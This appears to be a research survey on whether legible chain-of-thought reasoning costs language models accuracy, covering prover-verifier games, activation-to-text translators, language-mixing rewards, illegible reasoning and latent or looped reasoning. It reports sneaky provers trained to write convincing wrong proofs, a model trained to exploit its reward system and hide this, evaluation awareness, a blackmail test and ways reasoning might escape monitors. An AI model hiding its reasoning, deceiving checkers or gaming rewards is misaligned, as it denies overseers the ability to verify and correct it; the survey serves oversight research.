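The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution that the verifier scores below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution that scores above the average gains the difference between its score and the average if its answer suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Here is an invented batch of four solutions, with an average score of 0.5, and the reward each would earn in either role.

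| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 2 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but muddled | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and muddled | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Here, a helpful prover earns less reward for a correct but muddled solution than for a wrong but plausible one. The researchers also tried a reward that puts correctness first, as their theory requires, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any arithmetic. The reward that produced readable solutions therefore favors correct answers less strongly, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Using one set of weights for both provers may also contribute,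 since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, as the sneaky prover got better at producing wrong answers.

### What happened to accuracy and to readers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover for right answers alone. Its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. This prover reached about 80% accuracy, 20 points higher than the one trained in the game. The researchers called the gap a legibility tax, crediting Leike's essay on alignment taxes. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the game achieved half the improvement that training for correctness did. If the 20-point gap is the other half, the prover started at around 40%.

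The researchers then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people on whether solutions were correct. The participants had no calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimised for correctness as on less optimised ones. The effect was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader's check is most useful.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, but by the end the solutions were only as easy to judge as those it wrote before the game, when it had just learned from human-written derivations. The game raised the prover's accuracy by about 20 points without making its writing any worse.

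The evidence that the same tricks fool both people and small verifiers is weaker. People became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results.

They also proposed a remedy in which one model reasons freely and another turns its working into a justification for people. This would protect accuracy and avoid putting any training pressure on the working itself. They feared that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

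### Freezing the solver

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for right answers and then froze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new proof. A sneaky translator, which also receives the right answer, writes a convincing proof of some other answer, and a small verifier learns to tell right from wrong. They want the result to have three properties:

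- Completeness: if the translator's answer is right, the verifier accepts its proof.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every possible proof of a wrong answer.
- Faithfulness: the translator's final answer is the same as the solver's.

Completeness no longer requires the answer to be right, since the solver now handles correctness. Kim and Lee object that the older definition mixed up completeness and correctness. A model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs of the ones it gets right.

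Kim and Lee's main theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring proofs and the translators then respond as well as they can. At an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing. They prove that all three properties hold at every equilibrium, and that any verifier and translator with all three form an equilibrium with a suitable sneaky translator. For soundness, if the verifier gave some wrong proof a score above zero, the sneaky translator would switch to that proof. The verifier would then be making an error that a better verifier avoids, so no such proof can exist at an equilibrium.

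This shows that the game has the right target, but not that training will reach it. The theorem also sets no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that solved every problem itself and read only the last line of each proof would satisfy it, even if the rest of the proof were gibberish. For the proofs to be useful to a reader, the verifier must be too weak to solve the problems without them, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

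Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, for the solver and translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They trained on 16,000 school maths problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

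The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about one problem in the whole test. If these results are taken at face value, the translator removes a 35-point loss.

The ordinary game did unusually badly here, though, achieving about a quarter of the improvement that training for correctness did (12.7 points out of 47.4), compared with half at OpenAI. Kim and Lee changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss and the prompts. They also stopped the ordinary game after four rounds, because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, whereas the translator had eight rounds. The ordinary prover also lacked the separate space to reason that a solver provides.

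Kim and Lee list a comparison with a single model as future work. This model would reason privately and then write its proof, and only the proof would be rewarded for legibility. If it also scored 57%, the benefit would come from having separate space to think, and a second network would be optional.

### A proof with a step missing

The 99.8% match mostly shows that a language model can copy a number, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it. Accuracy also depends only on that number, so a translator that wrote unrelated text and then copied the answer would also have scored about 57%.

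So the table tests the part of the claim that could hardly fail. Kim and Lee have no human study to support the other part, that the proofs are easier to check. They report that the proofs generally became shorter and more structured, and they print examples from one problem. A librarian records 42 books borrowed yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many books people borrowed in total. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the translator's proof has 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then ends with 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's proof has the same two steps but ends with 126.

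The written steps give a reader no reason to prefer either proof, so the reader has to do the last sum to find out which is right. This is one example, and the sum is easy, but we might expect such an omission when the reward is based on the verifier's score, because a verifier that can add 42 and 126 doesn't need the addition written out. The verifier here had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, whereas OpenAI's prover took roughly a thousand times as much computing power to train as its verifier. Kirchner and colleagues got hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. With a weaker verifier, the translator might have kept the addition in, although Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier a third of the size and saw little improvement.

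Wrong answers are a bigger problem for the view. The solver failed on 43% of the test problems, and on those a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, without correcting it or warning the reader. Kim and Lee point out that, in the theory, it then does the same job as the sneaky translator. Their training reward softens this by penalising a proof of a wrong answer more the further the verifier scores it above average. They don't report how often the verifier, or a person, rejects those proofs on new problems, which would show whether the penalty works. That figure would be more informative than the accuracy table, because a solver that is right 57% of the time is much more useful if readers can tell which answers are right.

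"Faithful" here also covers only the final answer. The solver might have reached 168 by a lucky guess, and the translator would still supply a plausible derivation. This hardly matters for a maths problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the answer was found. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which is about how the model reasoned. An engineer checking a load calculation needs only legibility, but someone who wants to know whether a model meant to mislead a customer needs to know how it reasoned. Even the solver's own working may not match the computation behind its answer.

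The translator does have a practical advantage that the accuracy figures don't show, which is that it only has to run when someone is going to read the result. If its proof is as long as the solver's working, it roughly doubles the text the system writes, a tax of about 100% in Leike's unit. If people check one answer in twenty, the average tax falls to about 5%. A prover trained to be legible, by contrast, loses accuracy on every problem, including those nobody reads.

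### Turning activations into text

To find out what a model is computing, a translator has to work from something closer to the computation than a finished solution. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences.

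They start with copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Nobody knows what the right description would be, so the researchers train both copies to make the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals:

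loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The paper reports the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. A useless description would score 0 and a perfect one 1. The paper's translators scored 0.6 to 0.8, so translating the activations into language and back lost between a fifth and two-fifths of their variance.

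The model under study stays frozen, so reading its internal state doesn't change its answers. The legibility tax, measured in accuracy, is therefore zero by construction.

The verbaliser and reconstructor are in a similar position to two Hanabi agents that train together for score. The loss doesn't require their messages to mean anything to a person, so they could settle on a private code. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries written by another model, and by penalising the verbaliser for straying from its starting point. They then looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning. The writing still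 got steadily worse during training, and the researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code.

### How far to believe the descriptions

A substantial share of the statements in the descriptions are false, and more training didn't reduce it. For instance, one description from a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes. They also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

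Readers can check a description's claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is planning, which could be wrong more or less often. The researchers tested some of these claims indirectly. When Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, was partway through a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to use the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. The description had therefore picked up something that affects what the model writes, though editing it was far from a reliable way to control the model.

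In the largest test, the researchers checked whether a model registers that it is in a safety test or benchmark, which could change how it behaves. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their conversations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where the researchers tried it. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages themselves mean little because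 sampling a different number of tokens would change them.

One evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, had the opposite result. The model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion. Descriptions of only fifty tokens can easily miss one remark in a response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the remark didn't mention it. Suspicion may therefore be present even when a translation shows no sign of it.

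Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the translator to an automated investigator examining a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the investigator found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translator and under 3% without it, so it still failed in most attempts. The result also depended on which layer the translator read. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned the model's quirks but not the motive behind them. When the investigator could search the training documents that had instilled the motive, searching worked well on its own and the translator added nothing.

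An unreliable translator can still be useful if a person can check what it suggests. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translator's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would only have wasted some time searching. An automatic monitor that uses such descriptions to block a model's actions would do so without a person checking them first.

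### The running cost

The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. It is a copy of the model under study, so each of those tokens takes about as much computing as one of the model's own. The figures below are for a hypothetical response of 5,000 tokens.

| Activations read | Tokens the verbaliser writes | Extra, relative to the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 500% |
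| All 5,000 | 2.5 million | 50,000% |

Reading every token takes about as much computing as running a weight-sparse network, but a developer can choose when to do it. An overhead of 10%, which Leike thought might already be too much for a company in a competitive market, is enough to read one activation in 5,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to monitor a large model throughout its training. Building the translator also takes computing. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage of training took 16 high-end graphics chips a day and a half.

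Simpler translators need far less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a tool that reads the concepts in a layer with a single linear map, in effect one multiplication by a fixed table of numbers. They report preliminary results in which it brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Its output is a set of words rather than a sentence, so a person who sees "Russian", for example, would have to work out whether it refers to the user, the topic or the language of the reply.

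Tools that read activations will matter more if models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because of the worry that written reasoning will become a poorer guide to a model's thinking. The trend is also a problem for a translator like Kim and Lee's, which rewrites a solver's written working. If the solver writes down only its answer, the translator has no working to rewrite and must invent any proof it produces.

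## Does readable reasoning cost a language model accuracy?

Most reasoning models write out their reasoning, and people can often read it directly. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning in words people can follow makes a model less accurate.

One side holds that ordinary language is an inefficient medium for computation. At each step, a model's activations contain thousands of numbers, but the model writes only one token, which conveys at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Many of those tokens are spent on grammar and on phrases such as "let me check this". A model that could drop them, or invent a shorthand, should be able to do more with the same number of tokens. Requiring readable text can't raise the best score a model could reach, and on this view it must lower that score, though the size of the drop doesn't follow from the argument.

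The other side replies that models learned to reason from human text, so readable reasoning helps them most. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) partly supports this. The researchers took reasoning that models had written in Swahili or Telugu and inserted it while a model was answering questions in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when they first translated the reasoning into English, even though its meaning stayed the same. Familiar wording therefore helps, but a model that does better with English than with Swahili might do better still with text no person would write, and training that rewards only correct answers could teach it to write that way.

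### A reward for staying in one language

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and earns a reward for correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing discourages the model from switching languages halfway through a sentence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, noticed its models doing this. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the extra reward they introduced to stop it:

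language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

They added the language reward directly to the reward for the answer, with w set to 1 in the weighted sum J. To measure its effect, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The consistency of the model's language held steady with the reward and declined as training went on without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on a maths benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark.

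This is close to an ideal test, because the two runs differed only in the reward. But it used one fairly small model, and the reward measures so little of what makes text readable that a page of unrelated English words would get the maximum reward.

*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model meant to reason in the user's language. When the researchers removed the reward for using that language, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, so French speakers who don't know English could no longer read its answers.

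Unlike DeepSeek-R1, the earlier model R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning without the language reward. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students (79.8% against 77.9%), but lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). These scores don't show how much of the differences, if any, came from the language reward, because R1 also learned from hundreds of thousands of selected examples and had further training for general helpfulness.

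### Forbidding the other language

A researcher can also ban a language while the model is writing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that mixes Chinese and English. Without the ban, the model switched languages on 77.4% of 500 maths problems in Chinese, about seven times per problem. An ordinary chat model from the same family switched on 8.8%.

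The researchers blocked every English word at each step but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems in 500 (p = 0.0017), even though only 4.3% of the tokens had been in English before the ban. Switching to English can have an obvious use. For example, "undefined" takes one token, while either of its usual Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. The model also seems to know some technical terms better in English.

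On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, banning language switches raised accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that switching to English did harm because the model had seen most problems of this type in Chinese. They then trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help, and used it to allow or block each one. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the maths problems and 2.9 on the examination problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 over five repetitions. A model's natural way of writing is therefore not always its most accurate, so it may be possible to make its reasoning more readable without losing accuracy.

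The 5.6-point drop probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning readably. The model had never trained under the ban, so blocking a word as it was about to write it could force it into a sentence it would not otherwise have started. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. In DeepSeek's test, the model could adapt to the language reward during training, and its maths performance hardly fell.

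The loss in accuracy also depends on who is reading. Someone who knows both languages can follow a Chinese sentence that ends in "undefined", so the ban helps them little. When the problems were in English, the model switched languages on only 0.6% of them, so an English-only rule would have changed almost nothing. Without any ban, the model was about equally accurate in both languages. On this benchmark, an English reader could therefore have posed the problems in English and had reasoning in a single language with almost no loss of accuracy.

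### Reasoning in the user's language

The losses are larger for languages in which models have had little training. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six models the same questions in eleven languages, including Thai, Swahili and Telugu. When asked to reason in a particular language, the models often used English or Chinese instead. The researchers then wrote the start of the chain of thought themselves, a promise in the desired language to think in that language. On the hardest questions, this raised the share of reasoning in the right language from under half to more than 80% for every model, and more than 95% for the largest. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this change, averaged over the eleven languages.

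| Model | Competition maths | Graduate science | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

The most accurate model lost 15 percentage points of accuracy on competition maths, a third of its correct answers. It lost 3.5 points on school maths, where another model of the same size gained slightly. A Telugu speaker who wants to check a model's reasoning on a hard problem would therefore get substantially less accurate answers.

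Much of that loss may come from a shortage of examples, which more training could fix. After Qi and colleagues trained the 7B model on as few as 100 examples in a given language, it used the language more reliably but was still less accurate. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) translated English reasoning into 44 other languages, with no more than about 5,000 examples for most of them. They mixed these with English reasoning and ordinary multilingual instructions from the start. Their 3.35-billion-parameter model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which it had seen no reasoning. They report "minimal loss in performance" and dispute that a "multilinguality tax" is unavoidable, but the model still needed plenty of English reasoning in its training data to do well on difficult maths.

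### When the reasoning stops making sense

A chain of thought can be unreadable even to someone who knows every language in it. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in the reasoning of 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. The reasoning of Claude models was noticeably more legible. Among models with the same type of training, larger ones tended to produce illegible text more often, and it was more common on harder questions.

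Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose takes as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

Cutting off a chain of thought where it becomes hard to read doesn't establish that the illegible text helps the model, because the cut removes more than illegible text. Suppose a chain of thought runs to 4,000 tokens, becomes hard to read after 1,500 and works out the answer in plain English at 3,500. Cutting it at 1,500 removes the answer too. The model also loses 2,500 tokens' worth of computation, and would probably do badly even if all the missing text had been clear. Models also write more illegible text on hard questions, so the cut falls most often where stopping early does the most harm.

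A better experiment would keep the reasoning the same length and replace only the illegible part. If a plain-English paraphrase worked as well as the original, the content would matter but the strange wording wouldn't, and the model could use readable reasoning without losing accuracy. If meaningless filler of the same length worked as well, the model would need only the extra computation. The illegible wording would seem necessary only if both replacements failed. Cutting off legible reasoning at the same points would also show how much accuracy falls from stopping early.

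Jose discusses several possible causes of illegible reasoning. The text might contain a hidden code, it might be a side effect of training, or it might consist of "vestigial tokens", which once accompanied successful reasoning and which training never removed. In the last case, a developer could remove the tokens without any loss. The Claude models show that capable reasoning models can write legibly, but their training differed from that of the other models in too many ways to isolate how legibility affected their accuracy.

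### What a weaker reader can use

Someone who oversees a model needs to follow its reasoning, and clear sentences aren't enough if the model leaves out steps. Roytburg and colleagues' test is designed to detect such omissions. They take a chain of thought that led to the right answer and show a small model its opening portion, then a slightly longer portion, and so on up to the whole. Each time, the small model has up to 1,024 tokens to continue and answer. The score is

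U = average of A(x) over all x

where A(x) is the small model's accuracy after it has seen the first x% of the reasoning. A chain of thought scores well if the small model can take over early. A stronger model could cheat by stating the answer in its opening lines, so Roytburg and colleagues also recalculated the scores using only portions in which the answer hadn't yet appeared. The ranking of models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

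They collected 84,396 chains of thought on maths, science and law-school logic problems. Longer reasoning was generally more useful to the small models, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh of twelve for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second. An efficient chain of thought can be less useful to another model because it skips steps that the model that wrote it didn't need. Kim and Lee's translator, for example, left out the last addition.

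More accurate models were somewhat less useful, with a correlation of −0.39. This correlation can't show that one reduces the other, because the models come from different companies, had different training, and weren't compared with otherwise identical versions trained to help weaker readers. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the highest usefulness, so the two can go together. Roytburg and colleagues say their findings are correlational and leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists only because nobody was optimising for legibility.

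The score does seem relevant to oversight. When the researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning on maths problems, small models judging it raised fewer false alarms about the models that scored well (the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the precision of their warnings). On the science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, presumably because a small model can recheck a sum but can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned.

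In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the reasoning that works best for training models is also the clearest to people. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training examples included one of four types of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought, summaries of these in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations generated by an algorithm. For three of the four models, training on R1's chains of thought gave the highest accuracy. The algorithm's derivations did worse than the summaries and explanations.

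The researchers also showed each type of reasoning to 25 people, 100 in all. On a five-point scale, people rated R1's reasoning about 3.4 for how well they could understand and follow it, and the algorithm's more than 4.5. They found R1's much more demanding to read (4.65 against 2.31). People's ranking of the types was almost the reverse of the ranking for training.

This mismatch doesn't mean that a model must write unclearly to be accurate. The experiment varied the small models' training material, and nobody rated the reasoning those models then wrote. R1's chains of thought were also much longer than the summaries, so they differed in the number of worked steps as well as in tidiness. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to compare clear and unclear reasoning of equal length. A score of 3.4 is still above the middle of the scale, so people seem to have found R1's reasoning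 more tiring than incomprehensible.

### Reasoning without words

If language is an inefficient medium for reasoning, a model that can reason without it should do better. Normally, a model turns the latest token into a list of numbers and passes it through its layers, which produce a final activation called the hidden state. The model uses the hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, writes one of them, and turns that token back into numbers for the next step. In latent reasoning, the model does some of its multi-step computation without writing tokens. With a method called Coconut, the model feeds each hidden state back in as its next input for a set number of steps, then writes the answer. During training, these latent steps gradually replace written ones.

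*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes both kinds of reasoning with the same pair of formulas:

r ~ p(r | q), then a ~ p(a | q, r)

The model produces reasoning from the question, then uses both to produce an answer. Written reasoning is a sequence of tokens, while methods like Coconut use a sequence of lists of numbers. Other methods refine all the lists together, or keep the reasoning inside the model's layers without producing a separate sequence.

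A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, but a written token usually commits the model to one. This matters most in search. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a theoretical result about checking whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The number of latent steps needed grows in proportion to the size of the network, while the number of written steps needed by the known method grows with the square of its size.

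Committing to one value helps in arithmetic. A model that writes "126" can use exactly that number in the next line, but a blend of 126 and 128 is no use. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a matching difference between tasks. Coconut did better than written reasoning on ProsQA, a test that requires searching through linked statements, scoring 97.0%. Written reasoning did better on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, scoring 42.9%.

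Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds of reasoning in models of three sizes. All the methods in each row below start from the same model, so they have essentially the same number of parameters. The figures show the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly.

| Starting model | No reasoning | Written | Earlier latent method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
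| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

The earlier method, a relative of Coconut, matched written reasoning in the smallest model but fell 9 points behind in the largest. LOTUS, Fan and colleagues' own method, stayed within 1.5 points. It places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole model over them six times. Each run starts from the result of the one before:

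h(t) = f(E + h(t−1))

Here f is the model, E is the learned starting value of the blank positions, and h(t) is their hidden state after run t. During training, each position must also predict the corresponding token of a written solution. When the model is in use, it goes directly to the answer without writing these tokens.

LOTUS finished its reasoning in 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning, but it didn't use less computation. It runs the model six times over 150 positions, which takes 900 position-steps, while a written solution that fits into the same blocks takes at most 150. LOTUS is faster because a graphics chip can process all 150 positions at once, whereas a model has to write tokens one after another.

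Latent reasoning nearly matched text reasoning in accuracy and took less than half the time, but text was slightly ahead on GSM8K in the two larger models. LOTUS also depends on text for much of its accuracy. When the researchers removed the requirement to predict the written solution, the largest model's score fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. With the requirement in place, they recovered 71% of the solution's tokens by reading the most likely token at each position. Reasoning that a model never writes down can therefore be partly readable, at least on problems where people have supplied the steps.

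Fan and colleagues also trained the largest model to write its reasoning in full sentences instead of compact equations. It scored 68.4%, about 3 points lower than with equations, and took nearly three times as long (964 milliseconds instead of 339). But equations such as 42 × 3 = 126 are readable too, and many people would prefer them for simple arithmetic.

GSM8K problems rarely need more than six steps, so these experiments don't show whether latent reasoning would be as accurate as written reasoning on problems where current models write thousands of tokens, try several approaches and go back to correct mistakes.

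### Running the same layers again

LOTUS adds its runs to an existing model, but developers can also build repetition into a new model. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. This gives it the depth of a larger model without the extra parameters.

How impressive a looped model looks depends on what it is compared with. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters as competitive with ordinary models of tens of billions. But *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that a 3.5-billion-parameter model that loops 32 times does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters, and argues that researchers should compare models with equal training compute.

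In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary models on the same data. The looped model in the table has as many parameters as the smaller ordinary model and, with three passes, uses as much computation per token as the larger ordinary model.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, 1.4 billion | Looped, 1.4 billion | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
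| MATH (competition maths) | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

The looped model beats an unlooped model with the same number of parameters on every score, by more than 12 points on school maths. Compared with a larger unlooped model that uses the same computation per token, it is about a point behind on maths and reading and 9 points behind on common sense. It also took 1.4 times as much computation to train as the larger model, because it trained with four passes. Its main advantage is lower memory use.

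Other comparisons mostly agree. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro family of looped models, found that ordinary models did better than looped models of equal depth, counting each pass through a layer as a layer, though the gap narrowed in larger models. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models did worse on knowledge and general language at equal depth, but better on a set of simple reasoning tasks. Storing facts seems to need parameters, while some kinds of reasoning mainly need depth.

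None of this measures how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning readably, because a looped model can also write a chain of thought. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) trained a looped coding model to write out its reasoning, and the combined gain was larger than the sum of the gains from looping and writing separately. The researchers suggest that the text divides a problem into steps while the loops improve the computation within each step. If so, developers have a reason to keep the written reasoning when they add loops, although it may then record less of the computation.

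### How large a loss the direct tests support

A direct test would vary how readable the reasoning has to be while keeping the model, task and compute fixed. Many experiments on reasoning change more than that. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that asking for a chain of thought changes both the visible text and the amount of computation, and that latent methods often change the amount of computation too. Jose's cut has the same problem. Rankings of different companies' models, comparisons of training material and comparisons of looped and ordinary models all lack a task-only baseline that differs only in readability, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable.

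The language experiments come closest to answering this question. They suggest an accuracy loss of between zero and about 6 points for languages with plenty of training data, probably toward the lower end if the model is trained with the language requirement. For languages with little training data, the loss reached 15 points on hard problems in 2025, but Mofakhami and colleagues' work suggests that better data can remove much of it. The models in all these tests are small or old by current standards.

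All of these figures are for keeping to one language, which is a weak standard of readability because a person may still be unable to follow the argument. None of the language experiments measured whether a person could. Writing for a much weaker checker is a stricter standard. Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost 20 points under it, though their training method probably caused some of that loss. An experiment could narrow down how much the stricter standard itself reduces accuracy. It would train one model twice with the same number of tokens and, in only one of the runs, reward reasoning that a weaker reader can complete. Roytburg and colleagues' score could serve as that reward.

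Fan and colleagues' results suggest that readable reasoning may slow a model down even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Their 3-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate on school maths when it wrote its reasoning down, but it took two and a half times as long to reason in equations and nearly seven times as long in full sentences. A developer might therefore drop the written reasoning to give users faster answers, even if accuracy didn't improve.

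## Does the cost grow or shrink as models become more capable?

Fan and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the hardest problems it was given came from school maths. People who disagree about whether readable reasoning will cost more or less in stronger models often mean different things by "cost". One is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when its developer makes it legible. Another is the legibility a model loses when its developer does not intervene, for instance because a newer model writes down less of its working than an older one did. A third is the performance advantage of a less legible design over a readable one that takes the same compute to build and run.

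These can move in opposite directions, as the invented figures below show.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained for the task alone | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy, trained to stay legible | 56% | 89% |
| Cheating that a monitor catches if nobody trains for legibility | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a less legible design with the same compute | 61% | 94% |

The legibility tax falls from 4 points to 1 in the larger model. But without intervention, that model is much harder to monitor, and the advantage of the less legible design rises from 1 point to 4. Most of the evidence from 2026 resembles the last two rows, although the first two alone would suggest that the problem is going away.

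The cost may grow because more capable models can do more computation per token without writing it out. A small model that can't multiply 37 by 48 in one pass has to write out the partial products anyway, so a monitor can read them at no extra cost. A larger model may be able to give 1,776 directly. Requiring it to show the steps then means paying for text that no longer helps it answer, and competitors without that requirement can offer a cheaper product.

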